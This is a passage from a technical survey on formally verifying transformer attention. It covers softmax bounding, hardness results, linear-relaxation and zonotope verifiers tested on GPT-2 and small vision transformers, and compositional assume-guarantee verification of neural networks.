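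Softmax is easy to bound. Each attention weight rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise, so its exact minimum and maximum occur at two corners of the box of scores. The total change in the weights, adding up the sizes of all the increases and decreases, is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest change in the scores, regardless of the number of tokens.

If the values are fixed and each score has its own range, even the exact maximum of the output is easy to find. The derivative formula above implies that, at the maximum, tokens with values above the output have their highest scores and tokens with values below it have their lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens by value and try each possible cut-off. With n tokens, it compares n + 1 cases instead of all 2ⁿ combinations of highest and lowest scores. For example, if the values are 3, 1 and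 0 and the scores range from 0 to 1, raising only the first score to 1 gives an output of 1.94, raising the first two gives 1.69, and raising none or all gives 1.33, so the maximum is 1.94.

### Multiplying a varying query by a varying key

The scores, however, depend on the tokens, and a verifier needs to know which scores the tokens can produce. Ataei proves that this makes the problem NP-hard even for a head with only two tokens, one of which is the query.

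The proof uses the matrix norm ‖Q‖∞→1 from the maximum cut problem. One token contains a vector u and the other a vector v, and all their entries vary between −1 and 1. The query and key matrices make the score between the two tokens equal to

uᵀQv / T,

where T is the sum of the absolute values of Q's entries. The query token's score with itself is zero. A constant coordinate in each token fixes the values at 1 and 0, so the output is

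1 / (1 + exp(−uᵀQv/T)).

This output rises with uᵀQv, so its largest value determines ‖Q‖∞→1. The triangle's matrix has norm 4 and six non-zero entries of size 1, so the largest output is 1/(1 + e^(−4/6)), or about 0.66. An efficient method for finding the largest output of every such head would solve the maximum cut problem.

In the earlier one-token construction, attention supplied only linear maps, and the ReLUs came from the feed-forward sublayers. This construction has no feed-forward sublayer, so constraining feed-forward sublayers could not remove the hardness.

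Even approximating the maximum output closely can be intractable. Ataei considers two-token heads whose score varies over an interval of width between 1.12 and 2, so the ratio of the two attention weights can change by a factor of about 3 to 7. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can give, for every such head, an upper bound on the output that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range.

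To prove this, Ataei divides the score by an estimate of ‖Q‖∞→1 instead of by T. A semidefinite program computes the estimate in polynomial time and overestimates the norm by a factor of at most 1.785. A bound on the output within 1/200 of its range would then determine the norm to within a factor of 1.038. But Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method can approximate the maximum cut to within a factor below 17/16, or 1.0625, unless P = NP.

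This result matters for the tightness of the bound, the second half of tractability, but its threshold is strict. An efficient method whose error never exceeds 1% of the range would not contradict the theorem. The result also concerns the worst heads, not typical ones, and requires the tokens to vary in boxes. If the two tokens instead vary in balls around zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is the spectral norm of Q times the two radii. For balls with more tokens or varying values, the complexity is still open. The set that a constrained sublayer passes to attention therefore matters. A monotone sublayer naturally provides a box, the case with proven hardness, while a Lipschitz sublayer provides a ball.

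### When the exact maximum is easy to find

The problem becomes much easier if the query is fixed, because each score then depends on only one varying token. Let h_j be token j's value in the chosen direction. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ_j exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0.

Each term involves a different token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately. It then adjusts λ until the sum of the maxima is zero, and that λ is the exact maximum of the output. The method takes polynomial time when each token ranges over a box, zonotope or ellipsoid.

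Suppose one token has score 0 and value 0, and another has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −1 and 1. The attention output is at most λ exactly when e^t(1 − t − λ) ≤ λ. The left side is largest at t = −λ, where it equals e^(−λ), so the maximum output is the solution of e^(−λ) = λ, about 0.567. A bound that treats score and value as independent multiplies the largest weight, 0.731, by the largest value, 2, and gives 1.46. This bound is loose because the largest weight occurs at t = 1, where the value is 0.

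Word substitutions are also easy to verify for a single head, even when the query is one of the words that can change. The verifier fixes the query to each of its candidates in turn and solves the resulting problem. With ten words and five options each, it needs the scores of 225 pairs of candidates, plus each query candidate's score with itself, instead of checking almost ten million sentences. Enclosing the options in a box makes them easier to propagate through ordinary layers, but here it replaces a problem that can be solved exactly and efficiently with one that is NP-hard in general.

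| What may vary | Finding the exact maximum |
|---|---|
| Scores in a box, values fixed | Easy: sort the tokens by value |
| Tokens in boxes, zonotopes or ellipsoids, query fixed | Polynomial time |
| Every token, from a list of candidates | Polynomial time |
| The query and one other token, in boxes | NP-hard |
| The same, with a score range of 1.12 to 2 | NP-hard even to within 1/200 of the output range |

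These easy cases help mainly in the first block. After one attention sublayer, a token may depend on all the words it has attended to. The tokens then no longer vary independently, and the query can vary even at a position whose word is unchanged.

### Bounds on the heads of GPT-2

For the remaining cases, Ataei develops two polynomial-time certificates. The simpler one finds the range of each score, chooses the worst attention weights that these ranges allow, and gives every token its largest value. Like the bound of 1.46 above, it can combine weights and values that no single input produces together. Its error and the movement of the output both shrink in proportion to the radius of the perturbation, so the error remains roughly a fixed share of that movement however small the radius.

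The tighter certificate is a semidefinite program with extra constraints for the exponential function. It adds variables for products, such as an attention weight times the change in a token. These variables track which weights can occur with which values, and the error shrinks with the square of the radius. Ataei proves that this certificate's error cannot shrink faster than that in general.

The experiments cover all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model on five short prompts. Each normalized token varies in a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of the token's norm. Ataei measures how far each bound exceeds the true maximum and divides this error by the range of outputs the head can produce. When the query varies, the true maximum is unknown, so Ataei uses the largest value found by a search instead. The table gives medians for heads attending to five tokens. A value of 1 means the error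 is as large as the entire range.

| Query | Radius (% of token norm) | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's tighter certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 1 | 11.2 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Fixed | 2 | 16.8 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 0.5 | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 1 | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

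IBP gives useless bounds here, even for the smallest perturbations. The new certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, and their errors are typically 4 to 20 times as large. When the query varies and the radius is 1%, CROWN's error is more than twice the entire range of outputs the head can produce.

The new certificate is more precise than CROWN but much slower. With a varying query, CROWN needed at most 0.02 seconds per head, while the new certificate needed a median of 22 seconds for five tokens, 115 seconds for nine and 382 seconds for thirteen. Ataei describes a smaller version whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much precision it loses.

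GPT-2's attention is also very sensitive to changes in its input. The error shrinks with the square of the radius only while the attention scores can change very little, which for these heads requires perturbations below about 0.4% of a token's norm. At 1%, 94% of the cases fall in a range where several tokens compete for attention. In that range, every method gave loose bounds on small artificial heads. Splitting the set of inputs according to the scores, with 24 semidefinite programs per head, reduced the median error at 1% from 8.7% to at most 2.0% of the output range.

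The bounds would be nearly exact if one token always dominated. If its score exceeds all the others by at least γ, the weights can differ from full attention to that token by at most

2(n − 1)e^(−γ) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ)),

which for 100 tokens and γ = 10 is less than 0.01. But in only two of 6,480 cases could Ataei prove that one token dominated throughout the set. A more realistic constraint on attention might limit how far the scores can move. Ataei derives an explicit formula for the quantity that controls the error and suggests penalizing it during training, but has not tested this.

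The results apply to one head at a time. Because the residual connection adds the heads' outputs, a verifier can add their bounds to get a sound bound for the whole attention sublayer. That bound may be loose, since the heads may reach their maxima on different inputs. The perturbations also start after normalization, so the radii don't include any magnification by normalization. None of the experiments proves a property of GPT-2's final output.

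### Why errors from separate operations add up

CROWN bounds each operation separately, and Ataei shows how loose the resulting bounds can be when the operations are curved. For example, the sum x₁² + … + x_d² has a maximum of ρ² when x lies in a ball of radius ρ around zero. A method that handles each square separately needs a line above x_i² between −ρ and ρ. The line must be at least ρ² at both ends, so it is at least ρ² everywhere between them. Adding up d such lines gives a bound of at least dρ², because the method ignores that the coordinates cannot all be large at once.

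The variance inside layer normalization is a sum of this kind. For a ball around a token whose entries are all equal, bounding each coordinate separately overestimates the variance by a factor of d − 1, which is 767 in GPT-2. Better slopes can't fix this, because tilting a line doesn't lower its middle. Consistent with this, Ataei found that up to 500 rounds of optimization in α-CROWN changed the ratio of α-CROWN's error to the new certificate's by less than 0.1%.

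The theorem covers only the curved part of a function, which is what remains after subtracting its linear approximation at the original input. A head's output also has a linear part, so Ataei presents the theorem as an interpretation of the single-head results, not a proof. A separate test measured the curved part directly in 132 cases, following a change in one token through a complete GPT-2 block to the queries, keys and values of a head in the next block. The theory predicted that bounding each operation separately would make the bounds too large by a median factor of 140. At radii of up to 0.1% of the token's norm, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times as large as predicted, and the cases with the largest predicted errors were almost exactly those with the largest actual errors.

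The activation function in the feed-forward sublayer and the products of attention weights and values together accounted for 79% to 92% of the predicted bound. Constraining only the feed-forward sublayer could reduce the activation's share, but the products of attention weights and values would remain.

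## How well can standard attention be bounded as it is?

Verifiers can bound the outputs of an unmodified attention layer over a set of inputs in polynomial time, and for small transformers and small perturbations the bounds are often tight enough to prove robustness. The bounds can't always be exact, since even a single head is NP-hard to bound exactly. Ataei's conic certificate takes seconds to minutes per head. Methods for whole networks are usually faster. They split attention into simple operations and bound each one separately, so small losses of precision accumulate from block to block.

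### Planes around a product

An attention score adds up products of query and key coordinates. Suppose a verifier already has the limits q_L ≤ q ≤ q_U and k_L ≤ k ≤ k_U for one such pair. Neither q − q_L nor k − k_L can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L.

In the same way, (q − q_L)(k_U − k) ≥ 0 gives

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

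The right-hand sides are linear in q and k, so their graphs are planes, one below the curved surface qk and one above it. CROWN can use these planes in the same way as it uses the lines around a ReLU. Starting from q_U − q instead of q − q_L gives a second pair:

qk ≥ k_U q + q_U k − q_U k_U,
qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L.

For example, let a single input e range from −1 to 1, with q = 1 + e/2 and k = 1 − e/2. The product qk is 1 − e²/4, which lies between 0.75 and 1. Both factors lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so IBP gives a range of 0.25 to 2.25. e cancels in both lower planes, leaving the exact lower limit of 0.75. The two upper planes become 1.25 + e/2 and 1.25 − e/2, so each gives an upper limit of 1.75.

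The gap between the first upper plane and the surface is (q − q_L)(k_U − k). Its largest value is the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both ranges divides the maximum error by four. The errors add up over the coordinates of a head. GPT-2's heads have 64, so if every query and key coordinate can move by 0.1 in either direction, the error in one score can reach 64 · 0.04/√64 = 0.32. An error of that size changes the ratio of two attention weights by up to 38%.

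Shi and colleagues used such planes in their 2020 transformer verifier, always taking the pair based on q_L. Liu and colleagues point out that the second pair is equally valid and that neither is best everywhere. The smaller of the two upper planes, U₁ and U₂, is a tighter bound than either, and a ReLU can express it:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This expression is no longer linear, but replacing the ReLU with a line αz below it, with α between 0 and 1, gives the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. Every such α gives a sound bound. In the example, α = ½ lowers the upper limit from 1.75 to 1.25.

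Liu and colleagues propose two ways to choose α. The first sets α to 0 or 1 for each product, depending on whether U₁ − U₂ can go further below zero or further above it. But on a box these two distances are always equal, because both are the product of the ranges' widths. The results therefore presumably depend on how the program breaks ties, unless it computes the distances in some other way. The second adjusts all the α values together by gradient steps until the lower bound on the classifier's margin becomes positive. In one case where the fixed planes gave a negative bound, this optimization proved the property after about 800 steps.

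The experiments covered ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 verification tasks for each. Eight classifiers had one to six layers, with eight heads and a width of 512, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers. One word's vector could move within a 1-norm ball. The optimized planes certified about the same radii as the fixed ones with one layer, radii up to 3.6 times as large with six layers, and radii up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. The table gives the average time to find the largest certified radius on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one of the two data sets.

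| Network | Fixed planes (s) | α of 0 or 1 (s) | Optimized α (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

### Splitting softmax into simple steps

Softmax depends on all the scores, so the usual approach splits it into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. The sum is linear, and the other two steps are curved functions of a single variable, so a verifier can enclose each between two lines. It then bounds the product of the attention weights and the values with the same kind of planes it used for queries and keys.

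The order of the steps matters. Take two tokens whose scores each lie between 0 and 1. Computing exp(s₁) and exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) separately and dividing the ranges gives an attention weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing by exp(s₁) first turns the formula into

a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)),

which gives the exact range, 0.27 to 0.73. With zonotopes or linear bounds, this form also lets any dependence on the input that the two scores share cancel in the subtraction.

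Wide score ranges can also leave a verifier with no finite bound on the reciprocal in softmax. If s₂ − s₁ lies between −3 and 3, the lower of the two closest parallel lines enclosing the exponential falls to −10.7. The computed bounds on the denominator then include zero, so the verifier cannot bound its reciprocal. A verifier can tilt the lines to keep the lower one positive, but this widens the gap between them.

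Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, avoid the reciprocal altogether. For three tokens, let d₁ and d₂ be the other two scores minus the score of token i. Then

a_i = sigmoid(−d₁ − softplus(d₂ − d₁)), with softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The method replaces the sigmoid and softplus with polynomials and adds a proven limit on the error. It uses Chebyshev polynomials because they keep the error small across the whole range, whereas a Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the centre. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for inputs between −π and π. On the interval from −4 to 4, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial has an error of up to 3.46, compared with 0.00044 for the Chebyshev polynomial.

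Xie and Alanwar tested the enclosure on three scores of 1.5, 0 and −1, to find how far all three could move before the first might no longer be the largest. Comparing the scores directly gives the exact answer of 0.75, so any shortfall comes from the softmax enclosure. They proved a radius of 0.456 with intervals, 0.614 with Chebyshev polynomials of degree 1, and 0.654 with degree 2. Higher degrees did slightly worse than degree 2 because the set representation had to truncate more terms. They also tested a small three-class classifier, which was not a transformer, and there the Chebyshev version certified that the winning probability stayed above one half for radii that were on average 1.23 times as large as the Taylor version's.

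### The exact optimum over a box of scores

Other researchers bound softmax as a whole. In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on it, which a convex solver can use directly. But a verifier usually needs to bound only one weighted sum of the attention weights, Σ c_j a_j, where c_j describes how much attending to token j contributes to the final margin.

For fixed coefficients c_j and a box of scores, sorting the tokens by c_j and trying each cut-off gives the exact optimum, as in Ataei's analysis. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves this rule independently of the rest of the network and builds it into a CROWN-style verifier. It also proves that no sound method using only the coefficients and separate limits on each score can give a tighter bound.

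To apply the rule, the verifier first uses CROWN to bound the scores and find a lower bound on each token's contribution c_j. It then computes the smallest weighted sum for each row of attention weights and adds these minimums. When a feed-forward network follows, it also runs ordinary CROWN and keeps the higher of the two lower bounds on the margin.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on image classifiers with a single attention layer. In the table, ε applies to every pixel. The percentages are shares of the correctly classified images for handwritten digits, and shares of all images in the last two rows. The results in those two rows come from full blocks with residual connections and a feed-forward network.

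| Task | ε | CROWN (%) | With the exact softmax step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Grey CIFAR-10, full block | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The gains are largest on the two-digit task, where the bound on softmax was the main source of error. In full blocks, the bounds on the feed-forward network also matter. The networks in these tests were also weak, correctly classifying 70.8% of the unperturbed Fashion-MNIST clothing images and 34.6% of the grey CIFAR-10 images.

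On small attention blocks, the new verifier took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN. On one set of four-token networks, the new verifier certified 62.5% of cases at ε = 0.05. A verifier that splits the input set into smaller pieces certified 50.0%, even with up to 600 seconds per case. α-CROWN did better than the new verifier on a block with a residual connection, where it could adjust slopes across the whole network.

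The overall bound is not exact even when the softmax step is, because the method can still combine scores, weights and values that no single input produces together. It also takes the worst case for each row separately. These approximations matter more for longer inputs. In an artificial test at ε = 0.02, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8 and 0.7% with 16. It certified none with 32 or more tokens, although its bounds were still tighter than those from a method based on Wei and colleagues' bounds.

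### Multiplying two zonotopes

Zonotopes keep some of the dependence that a box discards. Suppose a query coordinate and a key coordinate share the same noise terms:

q = c₁ + Σ_i a_i e_i and k = c₂ + Σ_i b_i e_i.

Their product is

qk = c₁c₂ + Σ_i (c₁b_i + c₂a_i) e_i + Σ_(i,j) a_i b_j e_i e_j.

The first two parts already have the form of a zonotope. The last part does not, so the verifier encloses it in an interval and represents that interval by a new noise term. A product of two different noise terms lies between −1 and 1, but a square e_i² lies between 0 and 1, which makes the interval narrower. In the earlier example, −e²/4 lies between −¼ and 0, so the zonotope becomes

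qk = 7/8 + e_new/8,

with the exact range of 0.75 to 1.

However, the zonotope no longer records that e_new depends on e, so the next subtraction can lose precision again. Suppose one attention score is 1.1 − e²/4 and another is 1 − e²/4. The first is always larger by 0.1. If each has its own new noise term, the enclosure of the difference runs from −0.15 to 0.35, so the verifier can't prove which token receives more attention.

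Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021. Their multi-norm zonotopes put a single limit on the 1-norm or 2-norm of a group of noise terms, so they can represent a ball around a word's vector without first enclosing it in a box. A polynomial zonotope also keeps products of noise terms, such as e_i e_j and e², so the difference between the two scores above is exactly 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues use constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can also store equations that the noise terms must satisfy. If no normalization step comes before the queries and keys, their product is exact. The token with the highest score also has the highest softmax weight, so the method can check whether one token keeps the most attention without bounding softmax. It subtracts the scores and bounds the resulting polynomial term by term.

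If the query and the key each have 1,000 noise terms, there are a million products, and keeping them all takes a lot of computation. The program therefore keeps only the largest products and replaces the rest with one new independent noise term per coordinate, whose size is the sum of the absolute values it replaces. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, keeping 16 products was enough for nearly exact results.

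The improvement over linear bounds comes from the same kind of cancellation that determines whether IBP is tight. The exact query-key product depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. A linear relaxation bounds each query and key coordinate before multiplying, so it adds up the absolute values of those contributions.

In GPT-2's first block, the new method proved that the token receiving the most attention stays the same in 70.2% of the attention patterns tested, at ε = 0.001 with every coordinate of every token allowed to vary. A search found counterexamples in 27.3% of cases, so no sound method could have certified more than 72.7%. IBP certified 52.3% and CROWN 43.5%. The new method took about five seconds per text.

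Such proofs can also distinguish heads that seem to do the same job. Earlier research had identified two heads in this block as attending to repeated names. At ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues proved that one head's main attention target stays the same in all 60 sentences they tested with a repeated name, but they could prove this for the other head in only one.

### How the bounds widen with depth

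The first block enlarges the set that the second block receives. Zhang and colleagues tracked the width of the bounds through a small network with two blocks, four tokens and eight coordinates per token. They compared polynomial zonotopes with and without two extra facts: each token's attention weights sum to 1, and normalization fixes both the sum and the sum of squares of a token's entries before the learned scaling. The table gives the widths for ε = 0.05.

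| Point in the network | Without the extra facts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After attention in block 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| End of block 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| After attention in block 2 | 6.64 | 2.92 |
| End of block 2 | 1.40 | 0.61 |

The second attention sublayer widens the bounds by a factor of 23 without the extra facts and by 10 with them. Normalization then narrows the bounds.

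Attention weights must sum to 1, and using this fact can tighten their bounds. Suppose three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If each range is treated separately, the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest weight.

Normalization matters more for larger perturbations. At ε = 0.1, the average width of the bounds at the end of the network was 4,481 using neither fact, 656 using only the sum of the weights, 8.3 using only normalization and 7.6 using both. Normalization limits the width because no entry of a normalized token can exceed √(d − 1) in magnitude, whatever happened in earlier blocks. For GPT-2, the limit is about 55 before the learned scaling. Bounds that wide include every value the entry could take, so they prove nothing about a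 particular input.

In a similar network with four blocks, propagating the set step by step certified no attention targets in the third or fourth block. It also certified none in GPT-2's second block.

### The largest transformers verified so far

To bound blocks after the first, Zhang and colleagues treat all the earlier blocks as one function. They compute its Jacobian at the original input, use the largest columns as noise terms, and add a remainder that covers the other columns and the function's curvature. This avoids adding new noise terms at every step.

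The remainder is the weak point because a strict bound on it requires the largest change in the Jacobian anywhere in the input set. The program instead samples 30 points, takes the largest change it finds, and multiplies the estimated remainder by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A sample can miss the worst point, so the results in the next table are estimates rather than strict proofs, although Zhang and colleagues call them sound and a search found no counterexample in 450 cases. Lipschitz constants give a strict bound, but in the comparisons it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

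| Network and property | ε | Certified (%) | No counterexample found (%) | Time per text (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, final answer | 0.002 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, next token among the top 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 18 |
| GPT-2, main attention target in block 2 | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, main attention target in block 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | 2,700 |

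GPT-2 has 12 blocks and 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The share for GPT-2 fell from 90% to 40% when the predicted token had to stay ahead of the whole vocabulary instead of the other 19 leading candidates. Even for the top 20, the result covers only a small neighbourhood of 50 texts.

For final answers, the strict results with linear bounds cover much smaller networks. The six-layer classifiers of Liu and colleagues have about nine million weights in their blocks, and only one word's vector varies at a time. Finding the largest certified radius took about ten seconds with fixed planes and 11 to 16 minutes with optimized ones. The networks also use a simplified normalization, so the proofs skip one of the steps that a verifier of GPT-2 must handle.

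The vision transformers in this year's VNN-COMP are smaller still, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. All 3,072 numbers in the image may vary by 1/255, and a verifier has 100 seconds for each of 200 cases. The benchmark dates from 2023 and has not grown since. Ladner and colleagues explain that its designers left out images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample. A score therefore measures how far a verifier gets beyond plain linear bounds, not the share of all images that are provably robust. Leaving out most false properties also makes the benchmark a poor test of soundness.

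α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, won the competition overall. It combines optimized linear bounds with splitting, and it can split the ranges of curved operations as well as ReLUs. Another benchmark contains image generators and includes vision transformers among its architectures. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary. A verifier can cut a five-dimensional box into small pieces much more easily than a 3,072-dimensional one, so parameter counts alone say little about difficulty.

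### Tests with constrained feed-forward sublayers

None of these experiments tested feed-forward sublayers that are monotone, convex or Lipschitz-bounded by design. Liu and colleagues used ordinary ReLU layers, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used ordinary feed-forward networks, and GPT-2 and BERT-tiny were standard pretrained models.

The closest case is one of the two vision transformers in the competition, which was trained with a small penalty based on IBP. The penalty encourages tight bounds but does not guarantee any property of any sublayer. The two models also differ in their number of layers, the size of their image patches and the perturbations used in training, so comparing them would not isolate the penalty's effect. A direct test would be to run the same verifier on two transformers that differ only in their feed-forward sublayers.

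Zhang and colleagues found that independent noise terms from ReLUs and normalization made up only about 6% of the set entering the second block but caused 49% of the width of that block's score differences, because attention multiplies them by other terms. A feed-forward sublayer that added less noise could therefore make the bounds on the next block's scores much tighter. The 49% figure does not separate ReLUs from normalization, so it is unknown how much constraining only the feed-forward sublayer would help.

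A better verifier can also recover some of this loss without changing the network. Zhang and colleagues gave each of these noise terms its own label, so that the terms could cancel when scores were subtracted, and relaxed the ReLUs more selectively. These changes and a polynomial approximation of softmax together raised the share of certified attention targets in the second block from 25% to 80% in a network with eight coordinates per token, and from 4.2% to 75% in one with sixteen.

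## Can the parts be verified separately and the results combined?

A verifier can prove a separate statement about each part of a network and combine them into a sound proof about the whole. At every border between two parts, it needs a set that contains every value the earlier part can output but none that would make the later part violate the property. If the property is true, such a set exists, though it may be too complicated to describe. Boxes are simple enough to store, and researchers have used them to verify convolutional networks that were too large for earlier methods. But a box discards relations between coordinates, which matter a great deal in a transformer.

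### Assumptions and guarantees

Researchers developed this approach, assume-guarantee reasoning, in the early 1980s for systems made of several processes. Checking the processes together would have meant examining every combination of their states. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy in 1981 and by Eugene Stark in 1985.

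A contract ⟨A, N, G⟩ is the statement that if the input of component N lies in the set A, its output lies in the set G. Two components in sequence obey a simple rule:

if ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, then ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩,

where N₂ ∘ N₁ applies N₁ first. For any x in A, the value N₁(x) lies in I, so N₂(N₁(x)) lies in G. The interface set I is N₁'s guarantee and also N₂'s assumption. Applying the rule repeatedly covers any number of parts.

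Systems with feedback need more complicated rules, because each component's assumption may depend on another's guarantee, and the proof then has to use induction over time. In a single run of a feed-forward network, information flows only forwards, so the simple rule is enough.

Contracts also save work when one part changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers who replace a learned component do not have to verify the whole system again if the new component meets the same contracts.

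### Contracts between a network and a machine

The easiest place to split the system is at the output of the whole network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. A neural network classifies the camera image, and a braking system reacts to the class. The contract for the network is that it classifies an image of a red light as "red". The contract for the braking system and the vehicle is that if the class is "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds.

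The network's contract is the difficult one, because nobody can write "an image of a red light" as a condition on pixels. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose grouping training images that are close together and have the same label. A verifier then tries to prove that every point within a certain distance of a group's centre gets that label. The proof covers only these regions, so while the car is driving, a monitor has to detect inputs outside them and trigger a safe response.

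They tested the search for regions on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known answers, they proved 177 regions safe. The network always gives the correct advice in 125 of these regions, and never gives one particular kind of wrong advice in the other 52.

Daggitt and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. A specialized solver proves the network's contract, and a general-purpose theorem prover uses that contract in a proof about the complete system. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis look for a set of states that a system with a neural controller never leaves. This set serves as both the assumption and the guarantee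 of a contract, so the contract holds for any number of time steps.

In these systems, engineers know what the values passed between components mean. For example, a class called "red" has an obvious role in the braking system's contract. The 768 numbers that represent a token inside GPT-2 have no obvious meaning, so a program has to find the interface set.

### Which interface sets work

For a given cut, the interface set must satisfy

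N₁(A) ⊆ I ⊆ {z : N₂(z) ∈ G}.

If the property holds for the whole network, the set of outputs that N₁ actually produces lies inside the set of inputs for which N₂ meets the property. Any set that contains the first and lies inside the second completes the proof.

If the interface set has to be a box, the best choice is the smallest box containing N₁(A). If N₂ maps any point in that box outside G, no other box can work, however much computation the verifier uses.

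IBP is a chain of such contracts with one contract per layer. Every interface set is a box, and the verifier computes each one from the box before it. Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives a chain with balls instead. If a layer f has constant L, then

⟨ball of radius r around c, f, ball of radius Lr around f(c)⟩

is a valid contract for every c and r. Both chains run from front to back without using the property, so they need no search, but their interface sets may be larger than the property allows. CROWN loses less because its final backward pass reaches the input before it uses a box, but that pass has to go through the whole network.

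A constrained sublayer has a contract that covers many interface sets. For a monotone sublayer, the contract from the box [l, u] to the box [f(l), f(u)] holds for any l and u, and a Lipschitz contract holds for any ball. When an earlier part changes, the verifier can therefore put the new set into the same formula, whereas it would have to prove a new contract for an unconstrained part.

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proved a related rule in the proof language Lean. Suppose each block of a transformer has a replacement whose output differs by at most ε_i, and block i and its replacement both have Lipschitz constant L_i. The outputs of the two complete models then differ by at most

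Σ_i ε_i · L_(i+1) · L_(i+2) ⋯ L_m,

where m is the number of blocks. The errors add up, but each one first passes through all the later blocks.

Andric estimated constants between 160,000 and 600,000 for five of the 22 blocks of the language model TinyLlama. If every block had the smallest of these constants, the formula would multiply an error in the first block by about 10¹⁰⁹. The largest difference Andric observed on ten prompts was 2.13, though it could be larger on other inputs.

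These estimates also indicate how much constraining the feed-forward sublayers could help. The feed-forward constants were between 1,100 and 1,900 in a ball of radius 1, while the attention constants were between 100 and 570. If every feed-forward sublayer had constant 1, or 2 with the residual connection, the factor would still be about 10⁴⁸, even with the smallest attention estimate in every block. It could be higher in a strict proof, because Andric calculated the attention constants from the weight matrices, which limit attention's constant only if its inputs are bounded.

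### How CoVeNN finds its boxes

The simplest way to use a box is to split the network in two. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) does this to fit a problem onto special hardware that searches over variables that are either 1 or −1. IBP or CROWN computes a box that contains the output of the first layers, and the hardware handles only the remaining layers.

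CoVeNN, a program by Duong and colleagues, can make several cuts and then tries to shrink the boxes. It uses an existing verifier, such as α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, to verify each part. Where possible, it cuts at the start of a layer and where few values cross the border, since each value adds a dimension to the box. It also tends to cut late and keep each part as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are fewer borders.

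The verifier first encloses the output of each part in a box, which becomes the input set for the next part. If the last box satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise CoVeNN starts a round of refinement.

For each part except the last, it searches for inputs that make the outputs as small or as large as possible. The smallest and largest values it finds, L_s and U_s, give a sampled range for each neuron at the border. The true range is at least this wide, but may be wider because a search can miss extreme values. The range from L_p to U_p that the verifier has already proved is certainly wide enough. CoVeNN chooses a candidate between the two:

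L = L_s − F(L_s − L_p), U = U_s + F(U_p − U_s),

with F equal to ⅓ or ½ in the experiments. It does this for the neurons with the widest candidate ranges and asks the verifier to prove the new limits.

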